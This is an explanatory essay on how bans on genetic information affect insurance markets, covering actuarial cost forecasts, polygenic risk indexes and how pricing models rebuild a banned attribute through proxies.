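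### Why the actuaries' forecasts disagree

To forecast what it would cost to ban life insurers from using genetic information, actuaries have to add up the costs from many genetic disorders and guess how carriers of each will behave. Their forecasts range from less than 1% of premiums to about 12%. *Lapse-Supported Life Insurance and Adverse Selection* (Haçarız, Kleinow and Macdonald, 2024) compares the main ones.

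The low forecast came from a research programme that began at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh in 1999. Macdonald and Yu (2011) summarised its results and found that adverse selection would cost a fraction of 1% of premiums except in extreme circumstances. Bob Howard, a past president of the Canadian Institute of Actuaries, produced the high forecast for the institute in 2014, while Canada was debating a ban. The institute publicised a more alarming version in a press release, *Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2014), in which premiums for term insurance (life cover for a fixed number of years) could rise by 30% for men and 50% for women. Lombardo adapted Howard's model to the United States for the Society of Actuaries in *The Impact of Genetic Testing on Life Insurance Mortality* (2018).

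| | Macdonald and Yu | Howard | Lombardo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disorders | 6 | 13 | 13 |
| Cover can last until age | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Cover that informed carriers buy | Mostly normal amounts | 75% of them buy ten times the normal amount | $700,000, over four times the average |
| Forecast cost | Usually under 1% of premiums | About 12% of premiums | 4–8% of claims on new policies |

The size of the policies matters most. Suppose only one of the thousand applicants carries the variant and everyone pays the non-carriers' price of 5,000 per 100,000 of cover. If she buys the same policy as everyone else, she costs the insurer 15,000 more than she pays, or 0.3% of its premium income. If she buys ten times as much, the loss is 150,000, or about 3%. Haçarız and colleagues also found, using a full actuarial model, that losses rose almost exactly in proportion to the amount of cover carriers bought.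 They call it "precautionary" adverse selection when carriers buy to meet ordinary needs, and "speculative" when they buy an abnormally large policy as a gamble.

Nobody in the Huntington's or Alzheimer's studies recorded a purchase close to tenfold, but the studies were not designed to find one. Oster and colleagues could see whether people had long-term care cover but not how much, and hardly anyone has studied the amount of life insurance that carriers buy. A tenfold policy would also cost ten times the premium, and an insurer that checks whether the amount makes sense for the applicant's income might refuse to sell it. If the insurer does not check, or if investors pay the premiums in return for a share of the payout, Haçarız and colleagues warn that losses could grow "almost without limit".

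Lombardo's forecast also depends heavily on how many people take tests. He assumes that one person in 30 does so each year, which would give two-thirds of the population a result within 20 years if nobody took a second test. When he halved both the testing rate and the amount of cover carriers bought, the forecast increase fell by 75%, from 4–8% to about 1–2%. Carriers in that version still bought about twice the average amount of cover. Different assumptions about testing and buying could therefore explain most of the gap between the high and low forecasts, even if the forecasters agreed about genetics.

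The estimated cost of a ban also depends on how long the policies last. Macdonald and Yu's policies ended at 60, before most people with a raised risk of Alzheimer's would fall ill, whereas Howard's customers could convert theirs at 65 into policies lasting to 100. Estimates based on short policies understate what a ban would cost an insurer that sells lifelong cover.

Both camps have a stake in the argument. Lombardo worked for Munich Re, which insures insurers, and Macdonald co-wrote both the low forecast and the later comparison. The comparison does at least lay out the assumptions, and on the evidence so far, Howard's figure of tenfold purchases looks more like a worst case than a central estimate. But in the low forecasts, Macdonald and his co-authors measure only the first round of losses. They leave out customers who buy less when the price goes up, which is how a death spiral starts.

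### Policies that lapse

Many people stop paying for life insurance before they die, and their policies lapse. Someone who knows she carries a dangerous variant has a reason to keep hers, so an insurer can lose money from her decision to keep the policy as well as from her decision to buy it.

This matters most for policies that insurers price on the assumption that many customers will stop paying. A customer who pays a level premium for life pays more than her risk costs when she is young, and the insurer builds up a reserve to cover her old age. Under the Canadian "Term to 100" policy, a customer who stops paying gets nothing back, so the insurer keeps the reserve. Insurers count on this money in advance and charge everyone less. In one example from Haçarız and colleagues, a man of 35 would pay £3,744 a year for £250,000 of cover if the insurer expected no customers to stop paying, and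 £1,586 if it expected 6% to stop each year.

Haçarız and colleagues then assumed that one policyholder in a thousand was a carrier with five times the normal death rate. If carriers bought the normal amount of insurance, they cost the insurer 0.26% of premiums when they let policies lapse as often as everyone else, and 0.67% when they never did. If they bought ten times as much, the figures were 2.58% and 6.57%.

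Different treatments of lapsing apparently don't explain the gap between the forecasts. Under Macdonald and Yu's method, customers pay each year for that year's risk and so have no reserve to forfeit, yet the losses were almost the same, 0.65% and 6.39%, when carriers never lapsed. Lapsing by ordinary customers mattered more than lapsing by carriers. If 5% of ordinary customers lapsed each year instead of the expected 6%, the insurer lost almost 10% of premiums even with no carriers. An insurer that sells these policies therefore risks losses from any change that makes customers keep them, and a genetic ban is only one possible cause.

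People who buy long-term care insurance because of their genetic risk do not always keep it. *Lapses in long-term care insurance* (2023) reports that about a quarter of Americans who have such a policy at 65 let it lapse before they die, and that people with cognitive impairment do so substantially more often. A woman with APOE4 might buy a policy because she fears dementia, then lose it because dementia makes her miss payments. This is terrible for her, but it reduces the insurer's losses from adverse selection.

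### Markets that restrict genetic information

Canada should be the best place to check Howard's forecast. Its ban became law in May 2017, after the life insurers' association and the Canadian Institute of Actuaries argued for an exemption. Florida has barred life, disability and long-term care insurers from using genetic test results since 2020. But nobody appears to have published a systematic count of complaints in Canada or Florida, or a before-and-after study of premiums, claims or withdrawn products. Australia also has a ban, but it is only two months old.

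A decade with little change in claims would be weak evidence that a ban causes only small losses. In Lombardo's model, the extra claims start at less than 1% of the total and pass 5% only around year 30, because most people who buy life insurance do not die for decades. Nine years into Canada's ban, serious and trivial long-run losses would both be consistent with little change in claims. Insurers might raise premiums sooner if they expected higher claims, but a rise of a few per cent would be hard to distinguish from the effects of interest rates, competition and the pandemic.

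Britain has the longest record. Its insurers have followed some version of a code on genetic testing since 1997, and the current version is a voluntary agreement with the government. It lets insurers consider a predictive test (one taken by someone without symptoms) only if the test is for Huntington's disease and the customer wants more than £500,000 of life cover. According to *Genomics and Insurance in the United Kingdom*, the annual reports on the code suggest that genetic information has had a limited effect on insurance in all but a few cases. But customers need not declare most results, so it is impossible to tell from the reports how many people bought cover knowing that they were at high risk.

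*The Potential Economic Impact of a Ban on the Use of Genetic Information for Life and Health Insurance*, a wider survey written in 2012 during the Canadian debate, similarly observed that life insurers in many European countries had no access to customers' genetic test results and that no important negative consequences were apparent. This is evidence against the prediction that a ban quickly wrecks a market. It doesn't rule out a cost of a few per cent, and far fewer people had taken a genetic test then.

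The British experience also may not carry over to stricter bans, because British insurers can still ask about family history. Lombardo estimated that claims on new policies would rise by 4–8% if American insurers couldn't use test results, and by 5–10% if they couldn't use family history either. He thought the true difference would be larger, because insurers use family history for many conditions outside his list of 13.

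### People who avoid the test

Supporters of a ban also want to stop people refusing useful tests out of fear of insurers. When British insurers began asking applicants in 1987 whether they had ever taken an HIV test, critics similarly feared that people would avoid the test and unknowingly pass on the virus.

*Genomics and Insurance in the United Kingdom* cites several studies in which people at genetic risk refused testing, or leaned towards refusing, because they feared discrimination by insurers. The Monash University finding mentioned at the start, that worries about insurance explained more than half of the dropouts from a study, is a share of those who dropped out, so the share of all participants could be much smaller. If 20 of 1,000 participants dropped out, 11 of them over insurance, then insurance would have deterred about 1% of participants.

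Monash's A-GLIMMER project surveyed and interviewed consumers, health professionals and people in the financial industry about the partial ban that Australian life insurers voluntarily adopted in 2019. Surveys and interviews can show that the fear is real and that some people act on it. They are much less able to show how many more people would take a test under a ban, because people often have several reasons for refusing and may mention the one that is easiest to explain. Comparing the change in testing rates after a ban with the change in a similar place without one would give much stronger evidence.

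Only 5–10% of people at risk of Huntington's disease take the genetic test, and it is hard to separate the reasons why the rest don't. Oster and colleagues report widespread fear of genetic discrimination among people at risk, but they also point out that the disease has no cure and that people are afraid of being unable to live with a bad result. Banning insurers from using test results would not address either of those last two reasons. A ban might do more to encourage BRCA testing, because a woman who learns that she is a carrier can have extra screening or preventive surgery.

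The fear also does not match what insurers do. The long-term care insurers in the Huntington's study did not ask about genetic risk, but many people at risk may have believed that they would be turned down. A ban can encourage testing only if people hear about it and trust it. If it does, more people will know their risk when they apply for insurance, and in Lombardo's model the cost of the ban rises in proportion to the testing rate.

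## What better genetic prediction would do to a pool under a ban

The forecasts in the last section covered at most 13 disorders, nearly all caused by rare variants of single genes. The genetic risk of most cancer, heart disease and diabetes instead comes from a very large number of variants that each have a tiny effect. A *polygenic index*, which many researchers call a polygenic risk score, adds up these effects into one score for a disease. Companies that sell ancestry tests now include such scores in reports that often cost less than $150. Very few people carry the Huntington's variant, but everyone has an index for every common disease, so many more insurance buyers could learn something about their risk that a ban would keep insurers from using.

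### How an index works, and what limits it

To build an index, researchers first compare the DNA of many people who have a disease with the DNA of many who do not. The prostate cancer index that Azevedo and colleagues used came from a study of about 79,000 men with the disease and 61,000 without it. For each variant, such a study estimates how much an extra copy raises or lowers the risk. Researchers then correct these estimates for the fact that people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, and use them as weights. A person's index is

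G = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is the number of copies of a variant that the person has (0, 1 or 2) and each w is its weight. The best current indexes add up a million or more variants. A sum of so many small terms follows a bell curve, so most people score near the average.

The weights are estimates, and their errors add noise to the index. Larger studies reduce the noise. In the early 2000s, indexes for height accounted for none of the variation between people, but the latest one, from a study of 5.4 million people, accounts for 45% of it among people of European ancestry.

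However, no amount of data can make an index perfect. Geneticists think of a disease as having an underlying *liability*, a continuous measure of susceptibility, and people become ill if their liability passes a threshold. *Heritability* is the share of the variation in liability that comes from genetic differences. Environment, behaviour and luck account for the rest. An index uses only genotypes, so heritability sets the limit on how much it can predict. (It can exceed the limit slightly if a variant happens to be more common among people who share, say, a diet.)

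There are two common ways to estimate heritability. One compares identical twins with fraternal twins, who share half as much of their genetic variation on average. If liability had a correlation of 0.60 between identical twins and 0.35 between fraternal twins, heritability by the simplest formula would be twice the difference, or 50%. This assumes that only genes make identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. The other method tests whether unrelated people with slightly more similar DNA are also more alike in disease. It usually gives a lower figure because it misses many rare variants.

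For prostate cancer, the twin estimate is 57% and the estimate from unrelated people is 18%, while today's index accounts for 9.9%. Azevedo and colleagues expect future indexes to reach at least the lower estimate and treat the higher one as a ceiling, but don't predict when indexes will reach either. Reaching the ceiling may take a long time. Twin studies usually put the heritability of height at about 80%, so even with data from the 5.4 million people in the height study, that index is only a little over halfway to its ceiling.

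### Why common variants matter more than rare ones

A variant's effect on a pool depends on how many people carry it as well as how dangerous it is. *The Importance Of Genetics On Mortality and Morbidity Risk* (Banthorpe, Russell and Courquin, 2019) compared rare and common variants for breast cancer, using data from UK Biobank, a research database of half a million British volunteers. It presented early results from research at King's College London funded by the authors' employer, RGA, a company that insures insurers.

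Banthorpe and colleagues ranked about 144,000 women without serious existing illness by their polygenic index. The top 1% developed breast cancer at 2.7 times the rate of women in the middle fifth, and the bottom 1% at 0.44 times that rate. They then assumed that women would buy insurance in proportion to their risk, so the top 1% would be 2.7 times as likely to buy it as the middle fifth. In this scenario, breast cancer among policyholders rose by 12.6%. Adding BRCA variants raised it by only a further 2.2%, assuming that 0.2% of women carry one and have five times the usual odds of the disease.

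Insurers can also spot many of the rare variants without a genetic test, by asking about family history. A parent with a BRCA variant passes it on to half of her children on average, so cancers cluster in the family. An index is harder to infer from relatives. Each parent passes on a random half of their DNA, so two brothers can have very different indexes, and a man with a high index may have no affected relative.

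In the data that Azevedo and colleagues used, family history, age and the other non-genetic facts available to insurers accounted for 22.9% of the variation in liability to prostate cancer. Adding today's index raised this to 31.2%, so 8.3 of the 9.9 percentage points that the index explains on its own were new information.

### A market where only buyers see the index

Azevedo and colleagues (May 2026 version) studied critical illness insurance, which pays a lump sum when a doctor diagnoses a disease listed in the policy. This insurance suits the question because an index predicts the same event that triggers the payment. The study used genetic data, survey answers and health records from 446,570 people in UK Biobank.

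In the imagined market, everyone buys a policy at 35 and keeps it until 65. If we ignore interest and people who stop paying, the insurer's cost therefore depends on each buyer's chance of getting a covered disease by 65. Insurers may use non-genetic facts such as smoking, weight, blood pressure and family history. They put everyone whose predicted risk is between 0.75 and 1.25 times the average into a "standard" class and charge them all the same price.

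Azevedo and colleagues then changed only what the buyers know. In the first scenario, buyers know only the non-genetic facts. In the second, they all also know their current index. In the last two, they know a future index as accurate as the lower or higher estimate of heritability allows.

Nobody has a future index yet, so the researchers had to simulate it. They treated today's index as the future one plus random noise, with

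share of today's index that is noise = 1 − (accuracy today / future accuracy),

where accuracy means the share of variation in liability that an index accounts for. For prostate cancer, the noise is 1 − 9.9/18, or 45%, at the lower limit and 1 − 9.9/57, or 83%, at the upper limit. A man's current index and other characteristics therefore fit a range of possible future scores. The researchers drew ten scores from that range for each person and calculated the risk that went with each. This shows how widely risks would spread across the population, but it cannot show which people would turn out to have a high risk.

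### The prostate cancer example

Take a policy that pays $100,000 if a man is diagnosed with prostate cancer by 65. Men in the standard class have an average risk of 5.2%, so the fair common price is about $5,200. If buyers know only the non-genetic facts, the implicit tax (the extra buyers must pay to share a pool with everyone riskier) is about 6%. As in Hendren's work, this is the lowest tax that anyone in the bottom 80% of the class faces.

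With today's index, the markup rises to 60%. A man at the 80th percentile now knows that his risk is 7.7%, but men at or above that point have an average risk of nearly 12%. If they were the only buyers, he would have to pay a price based on that average. Hendren estimated markups of 43% to 83% for markets that had failed, so this policy would already be at risk of failing if every man knew his index.

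A future index would raise the tax to 87% at the lower limit of accuracy and 427% at the upper limit. At the lower limit, the man at the 5th percentile would have a 0.4% risk and the man at the 95th a 16.5% risk, but the insurer would have to offer them the same price. At the upper limit, three-fifths of the men would know their risk is below 1%. They would get back less than $1,000 on average from a policy priced at $5,200.

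*Genomics and Insurance in the United Kingdom* is more doubtful about polygenic scores, suggesting that they may not be particularly predictive of the factors insurers use. Today's prostate index is a poor diagnostic test, since about 88% of the men in its top fifth will not get the disease by 65. But it can still make a large difference to a pool, because men who know they are in that top fifth could pay the common price of $5,200 for cover worth nearly $12,000 on average.

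### Covering several diseases at once

Critical illness policies typically cover 20 to 50 conditions, so a policy for prostate cancer alone is an extreme case. Azevedo and colleagues also simulated a policy for men that covered six diseases: prostate cancer, colorectal cancer, coronary artery disease, type 2 diabetes, Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia. The policy for women covered breast cancer instead of prostate cancer. The table shows the implicit tax for these two policies and three single-disease policies.

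| Policy | Non-genetic facts only | Today's index | Future index, lower limit | Future index, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 6% | 60% | 87% | 427% |
| Breast cancer | 7% | 37% | 58% | 110% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 18% | 65% | 134% |
| Six diseases, men | 9% | 31% | 54% | 244% |
| Six diseases, women | 9% | 27% | 46% | 146% |

Combining diseases in one policy makes buyers' risks more alike, because a man with a high index for prostate cancer may have a low one for diabetes. With today's indexes, the men's policy has a tax of 31%, within Hendren's range of 7–35% for working markets. With future indexes, the tax rises to 54% at the lower limit and to 244% at the upper limit, far above any of his estimates. Even at the lower limit, men at the 5th and 95th percentiles have risks of 7.8% and 50.4%.

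Coronary artery disease has the lowest tax with today's index because the non-genetic facts already predict it well, and adding the index explains only one more percentage point of the variation.

### From risk to purchases

Azevedo and colleagues also built a model of supply and demand to account for how much people want insurance. Their data came from the Health and Retirement Study, the American survey Hendren had used. Its participants had answered questions about gambles with their income, which gave an estimate of how much each person disliked risk. The simulated policy paid out for heart problems, a broader category than coronary artery disease.

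The study's model is set up to match the British market, where insurers pay out roughly half of their critical illness premiums in claims. Before buyers learned their index, 30% of people in the model bought the policy. This figure matches critical illness sales as a share of term life insurance sales, a comparison used in the study's appendix because British insurers mostly sell the cover as an addition to life policies. Purchases fell to 21.4% when everyone knew their current index, and to zero with either future index.

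The fall to zero depends heavily on the insurers' costs as well as on genetics. To match the British figures, the model needed insurers to spend 26 cents per dollar of cover on top of claims, and illness to reduce a person's consumption by 12.5%. The most that someone would pay for a dollar of cover, u, is then given by

u / (1 − u) = [r / (1 − r)] × (1 − 0.125)^(−γ),

where r is the person's risk and γ is their relative risk aversion, which was between 6 and 10 for most participants.

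If γ is 8, someone with a 25% risk would pay up to 49 cents, but the insurer needs 25 cents for claims plus 26 cents for its other costs, or 51 cents in total. Someone with a 50% risk would pay up to 74 cents for cover that costs 76 cents to provide. Neither would buy even if the insurer knew their risk and charged them exactly what it cost to cover them. So even before anyone took a genetic test, the simulated market had very little margin between what people would pay and what cover cost.

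Without the 26 cents in running costs, people with risk aversion between 6 and 10 would accept an implicit tax of about 120–280%. The tax on this policy was only 52% with a future index at the lower limit. A market with much lower running costs might therefore shrink instead of disappearing, at least until indexes became more accurate than that.

People may also respond less strongly than in the model. Only half of the known Huntington's carriers in the last section had bought long-term care insurance, although it was very good value for them. Banthorpe and colleagues tried two weaker responses in their breast cancer example. When purchases responded half as strongly to risk, the increase in breast cancer among policyholders fell from 12.6% to 6.6%. When women with a low index also bought as usual, it fell to 5.0%.

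These increases look mild next to the implicit tax of 37% for breast cancer, but they include only the rise in average claims after one round of purchases, before any customers left because of higher prices. *Multifactorial disorders and polygenic risk scores* (Maxwell, Russell and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the research, concluded that the indexes add information beyond normal underwriting, but that more research was needed on how consumers would use that information.

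In *A simulation study for multifactorial genetic disorders*, Zhao, Salter-Townshend and O'Hagan (2023) gave each person in a simulated population a liability to heart disease, parents with liabilities of their own, and a polygenic index. They then tested three assumptions about how people would use the index when buying critical illness cover. The accuracy of the index had the largest effect on the premiums insurers would need to charge, and the share of people who knew their index also had a substantial effect.

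### How many buyers will know their index, and how well

Azevedo and colleagues assumed in their main results that every buyer knew their index. When they assumed that only 10% did, there was little adverse selection even with the most accurate future index. People who have not been tested have no genetic reason to leave the pool, and their average risk keeps the price down. When 50% of buyers knew their index, the tax remained high for every single-disease policy with either future index. For the six-disease policies, the tax was just below Hendren's range for failed markets at the lower limit of accuracy and inside that range at the upper limit.

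This fits what insurers report now, when few people know their index. In a survey of the American critical illness market published in 2023, every company said that its claims were at or below what it had expected. But testing could cause trouble without becoming common. If people considering insurance are more likely to take a test, the share of applicants who have taken one could be much higher than 10% even if only 10% of all adults have.

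Insurers may help to spread this knowledge. In early 2024, MassMutual, an American life insurer, began offering its customers free genetic tests from Genomics plc, as *Principles and Policy Recommendations for Comprehensive Genetic Data Governance* (2025) describes. MassMutual said that it would not receive individual results and that current policies would not change. Customers can still use their results to decide whether to keep their policy or buy more cover.

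Public health services could have a larger effect. Britain's National Health Service has begun trials that aim to tell millions of patients about their indexes, but such programmes may not become routine. PHG Foundation's *Polygenic scores and public health services* (2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about which benefits, harms and alternatives mattered in each use, and less about whether there was enough data.

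Azevedo and colleagues also assume that buyers correctly combine their index with everything else they know about their health. Few people could do this alone, but software can do it for them. PHG Foundation's *What the BOADICEA breakthrough means for health policy* describes a breast cancer model that combines a polygenic index with BRCA results, family history, lifestyle and reproductive history. But a buyer who sees only "top 10% genetic risk" may misjudge her chance of illness. If such mistakes are mostly random, they weaken the link between risk and purchases and reduce adverse selection. If high scores frighten people more than low scores reassure them, sales to high-risk buyers could rise while low-risk buyers stay.

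The results also apply only to people of European ancestry. Azevedo and colleagues excluded everyone else because accurate indexes for other groups are not yet readily available. In a mixed pool, someone whose ancestry makes the index unreliable would, much like someone untested, learn little about whether the policy was a good deal for him, but he would still pay more if better-informed people with high risks bought more cover. Adverse selection could then move money from groups that genetic research has neglected to members of the group it has studied most.

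The study may understate the problem for two other reasons. UK Biobank participants were at least 39 when researchers last recorded their data, so the simulated insurers could sort people using blood pressure and illnesses from middle age or later. An insurer selling to a 35-year-old doesn't have that information, so the index would probably add more to what the insurer knows. *Influence and role of polygenic risk score* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found that indexes had a stronger effect for early-onset cases in 12 of the 16 diseases it compared by age of onset, and policies that end at 65 mostly pay for early cases. Better prediction from non-genetic data would reduce the problem by letting insurers see more of the risk themselves.

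### Why life and health insurance may differ

Life insurance is the closest to critical illness insurance, because a single event triggers the payment. But death has many causes, and twin studies put the heritability of adult lifespan at only about 25%. Current genetic indexes for lifespan predict little. In *Genetic risk scores in life insurance underwriting*, Karlsson Linnér and Koellinger instead combined scores for many diseases and causes of death. After adjusting for facts insurers normally use, they found that the tenth of people with the highest genetic liability had a median lifespan 2.6 years shorter.

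That difference matters for a policy that lasts until death. It may matter much less for one that ends at 65, because the median person dies long after that. Knowing an index can also change the risk. A man who learns he has a high risk of prostate cancer may have more screening, which could find a cancer early enough to cure it. His critical illness insurer would then pay a claim when the cancer is diagnosed, while his life insurer would avoid one.

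Health insurance covers a person's total medical costs, which depend on many conditions and on how doctors treat them. A study of 56,396 pairs of twins insured by a large American company put the heritability of claim costs at 29%, according to Azevedo and colleagues. Current genetic indexes predict these costs poorly, although the GenCOST research group is building a better one with data from more than two million people. Contract length also matters. A 35-year-old with a high index for heart disease may expect few extra costs in the coming year, so with a one-year health policy she can wait until she is older to choose more generous cover. With critical illness insurance, she has a reason to buy at 35 because she can lock in the price for 30 years.

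Long-term care insurance is the hardest to assess. Azevedo and colleagues knew of no genome-wide study of how much care people need or what it costs, so researchers cannot yet build an index for either. Buyers can still use an index for Alzheimer's disease.

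## How a model rebuilds a banned attribute

The insurers in the last three sections obeyed the ban, and the danger came from buyers who knew more than the insurers did. An insurer can also undo a ban without meaning to. If it deletes the genetic column and fits a pricing model to the remaining data, the model usually shifts part of the gene's effect onto permitted items that are more common among carriers.

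### Where the effect of a deleted column goes

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Let a be 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else, let x be a permitted item, and suppose a person's chance of a claim is

y = c + βx + γa,

where c is a constant, β is the effect of the permitted item itself and γ is the effect of the gene. Without the column for a, the model has to predict y from x alone. But x also helps to predict a:

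a = d + δx + remainder.

Here δ is the slope of a on x, or how much more common the gene is among people who have the item, and the remainder is uncorrelated with x. Putting the second equation into the first gives

y = (c + γd) + (β + γδ)x + γ × remainder.

The weight on x is now β + γδ, its own effect plus the gene's effect times the slope.

The example of the thousand applicants shows this if we add a flag to the insurer's files that marks 80% of carriers and 20% of everyone else. The flag itself doesn't affect claims, so 20% of carriers and 5% of non-carriers claim whether or not they are flagged.

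| | Carriers | Non-carriers | Share who are carriers | Expected claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 30.8% | 9.6% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 2.7% | 5.4% |

The slope is 30.8% minus 2.7%, or about 28 percentage points. Multiplying it by the gene's effect of 15 points gives the flag a weight of 4.2 points, all of which comes from the gene. The gap between the two claim rates is also 4.2 points.

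Collecting more records does not remove this borrowed weight; it only lets the insurer measure it more precisely. The estimate would typically be off through chance by about two points with 1,000 past customers and by about 0.2 with 100,000.

The borrowed part can reverse the sign of a weight. Suppose the flag marks people who get extra cancer screening, which lowers the chance of a claim by 2 points. The flag's weight is then −2 + 4.2, or +2.2, so the model predicts more claims from people who are protecting themselves. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, describes a similar distortion in which a salary regression gives education the wrong weight because it leaves out ethnicity. She adds that removing a protected characteristic clearly does not prevent discrimination, but that the lawyers she spoke to were "strictly for removing it anyway".

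Deleting the flag as well may not achieve much. Suppose the insurer has two such flags, and having one makes a person no more likely to have the other, both among carriers and among non-carriers. A regression that includes both flags gives each a weight of 3.6 points. If a regulator bans the first, the weight on the second rises to 4.2. Prince and Schwarcz predict the same result on a larger scale, with models relying on less intuitive proxies when a law bans the obvious ones.

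### Adding up weak clues

An insurer may have no single item as informative as the flag, but it may have many weaker ones. Bayes' rule shows how they combine. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, uses it to measure how strongly an item points to a protected group. (Sharma works for Upstart, an American lending company.) The rule is

odds after seeing the item = odds before × strength of the evidence,

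where the strength is the share of group members who have the item divided by the share of other people who have it. The odds that an applicant is a carrier start at 100 to 900, or 1/9. The flag's strength is 80% divided by 20%, or 4, so the odds for a flagged applicant are 4/9, which is the 31% in the table.

Suppose the model has several clues instead of the flag, each present in 60% of carriers and 40% of other people. One clue multiplies the odds that someone is a carrier by only 1.5 if it is present and by two-thirds if it is absent. But if the clues are independent within each group, their multipliers can be multiplied together, and the model only needs to count how many clues a person has.

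The usual measure of how well such a count separates two groups is the *AUC*, the chance that a model ranks a random person with the attribute above a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Number of clues | Average count, carriers | Average count, others | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 3.6 | about 0.80 |
| 25 | 15 | 10 | about 0.92 |

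The AUC rises because the gap between the two averages grows in proportion to the number of clues, while the random scatter around each average grows only with the square root of that number. Going from one clue to 25 makes the gap 25 times as wide and the scatter five times as wide.

A model can have a high AUC and still be unable to identify carriers with confidence. A typical carrier has 15 of the 25 clues, which multiplies her odds of being a carrier by 1.5 five times and brings her probability to 46%. A typical non-carrier has ten clues and a probability of about 1.4%. A careful statistician would not label the typical carrier a carrier on this evidence, but a model that predicts claims from the same clues would put her chance of a claim at about 12%, compared with about 5% for the typical non-carrier.

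Real clues overlap. Someone who buys running shoes probably also enters races and reads about training, so three items may hold little more information than one. If the 25 clues were five different clues recorded five times each, the AUC would be 0.73. Even if every pair of clues had a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, 25 of them would hold about as much information as seven independent ones. Adding more such clues could never bring the total above ten independent ones, so the AUC from counting them could not rise much above 0.8. A company with 10,000 items about each customer may therefore have far less information about their genes than 10,000 independent clues would provide.

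On the other hand, items can reveal more together than they do separately. Suppose two habits each occur in half of carriers and half of other people. If carriers always have both or neither, and other people always have exactly one, neither habit alone reveals anything about the gene, but the pair identifies every carrier. This is an extreme case, but it shows why an insurer cannot find every proxy by checking one column at a time. Sharma's test has this limitation because it looks for "simple" proxies, which are single features, and not for "complex" ones, which combine several.

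In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the permitted data at once, and reporting its AUC. This accounts for combinations of items, but an AUC averages over everyone and can miss a small group whose protected attribute can be inferred with certainty. If five of the 100 carriers had an item nobody else had, the item's AUC would be only 0.525, yet a flexible model could identify those five as carriers with certainty.

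### How the idea developed

Computer scientists first studied the problem as one of detecting discrimination in past decisions. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination aware data mining*, showed that removing every discriminatory attribute is not enough when someone can combine the remaining data with background knowledge. A longer version of the paper, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, gives an example. A lender's records don't include race, but they show that the lender put 95% of applicants from one New York neighbourhood in the bad-credit class, compared with 25% across the city. Census data show that 80% of the neighbourhood is Black. Only 5 of every 100 applicants there avoided the bad-credit class, so even if all 5 were Black, the lender put 75 of the 80 Black applicants, or 94%, in it.

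This calculation shows a burden on Black applicants without using any record of their race, but it cannot show why the neighbourhood has such a high rate. The same arithmetic shows that the lender also put at least 75% of the other residents in the bad class. The lender might be using the neighbourhood to avoid Black borrowers, or local unemployment might make everyone there more likely to default.

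Three years later, Dwork and colleagues considered much richer data. They warned that after months or years of online activity, membership of a group may be "embedded holographically in the history", or spread so widely that deleting any one part leaves it readable. The 25 clues behave this way, since removing one lowers the AUC by less than 0.01. Dwork and colleagues wanted to explore letting people name the attributes that advertisers must not use about them, but saw that this could fail because the user, the advertisers and the company placing the advertisements might all be unaware that the data encoded such an attribute.

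In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Barocas and Selbst brought the problem to a legal audience. They argued that the criteria that matter most for a sensible decision can also be reliable proxies for membership of a protected group. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018), Zuiderveen Borgesius's report for the Council of Europe, lists the five routes to unintended discrimination that Barocas and Selbst identified, with proxies last. Better data could fix some of the others, such as training a model on prejudiced past decisions. Entirely accurate data can still contain proxies, and collecting more data often adds more of them.

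A regulator might respond by banning any item too closely correlated with the protected attribute. But Barocas (2019) points out in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that there is no obvious way to decide how much correlation is too much, or when an item is relevant enough to keep anyway. Sharma shows how a simple cut-off can mislead. Suppose a lender treats an item as a proxy only if at least 95% of the people who have it belong to the protected group. The item must then multiply the odds of membership by 19 if the group makes up half the population, but by about 614 if it makes up 3%, so proxies for a rare group would nearly always be allowed. Sharma proposes requiring the same strength of evidence for every group, although the company still has to choose that strength.

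In 2016, Hardt and colleagues cited work by Pedreschi and colleagues on redundant encoding and proposed checking a model's results instead of its inputs. Under their criterion, a model's predictions should not depend on the protected attribute among people with the same actual outcome, such as those who repay a loan.

### Why the item is useful

None of this work settled which uses of a correlated item count as discrimination. Prince and Schwarcz define *proxy discrimination* as a seemingly neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it does so. In their example from the first section, charging more to members of the BRCA-testing Facebook group is proxy discrimination by genes but not by race, because the extra harm to Black applicants doesn't benefit the insurer.

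This can happen without anyone intending it. Banks and insurers once deliberately refused to serve Black neighbourhoods, but the insurer in the example may have trained its model only to minimise claims. It may not know that the model uses membership of the Facebook group or, if it does, why membership predicts claims.

In terms of the formula, an item qualifies if a harmful part of its weight comes from γδ. The flag clearly qualifies, because its own effect is zero and so all its weight comes from γδ. The screening example also qualifies, although screening has a real effect of its own, because "at least partly" is enough.

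Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguishes whether an item can recreate the protected attribute from whether the model uses that item. He classes Prince and Schwarcz's definition as requiring that the model use the item *because* it can recreate the attribute. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, use a less strict definition. They look for any part of a model that correlates closely with the protected attribute and influences the result, whatever the reason. They can then exempt inputs that a business can justify.

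The definitions differ on a risky hobby that raises the chance of a claim by 4.2 points and happens to be more popular among carriers. If the gene has no further effect on claims, Prince and Schwarcz would not call the hobby a proxy. Yeom and colleagues might, depending on how close a correlation they required. Prince and Schwarcz's definition seems to fit a ban on rational discrimination better, because it lets insurers charge for the hobby itself. It is also harder to apply, since it depends on why an item predicts claims.

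Their test of putting the banned attribute back into the model can also give different results depending on the fitting method. Tschantz gives the example of ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so tends to spread an effect over every item that correlates with the outcome. If the flag were a perfect copy of the gene, a ridge regression with a small penalty would give about 7.5 points to each, and the flag would appear to have an effect of its own when it has none.

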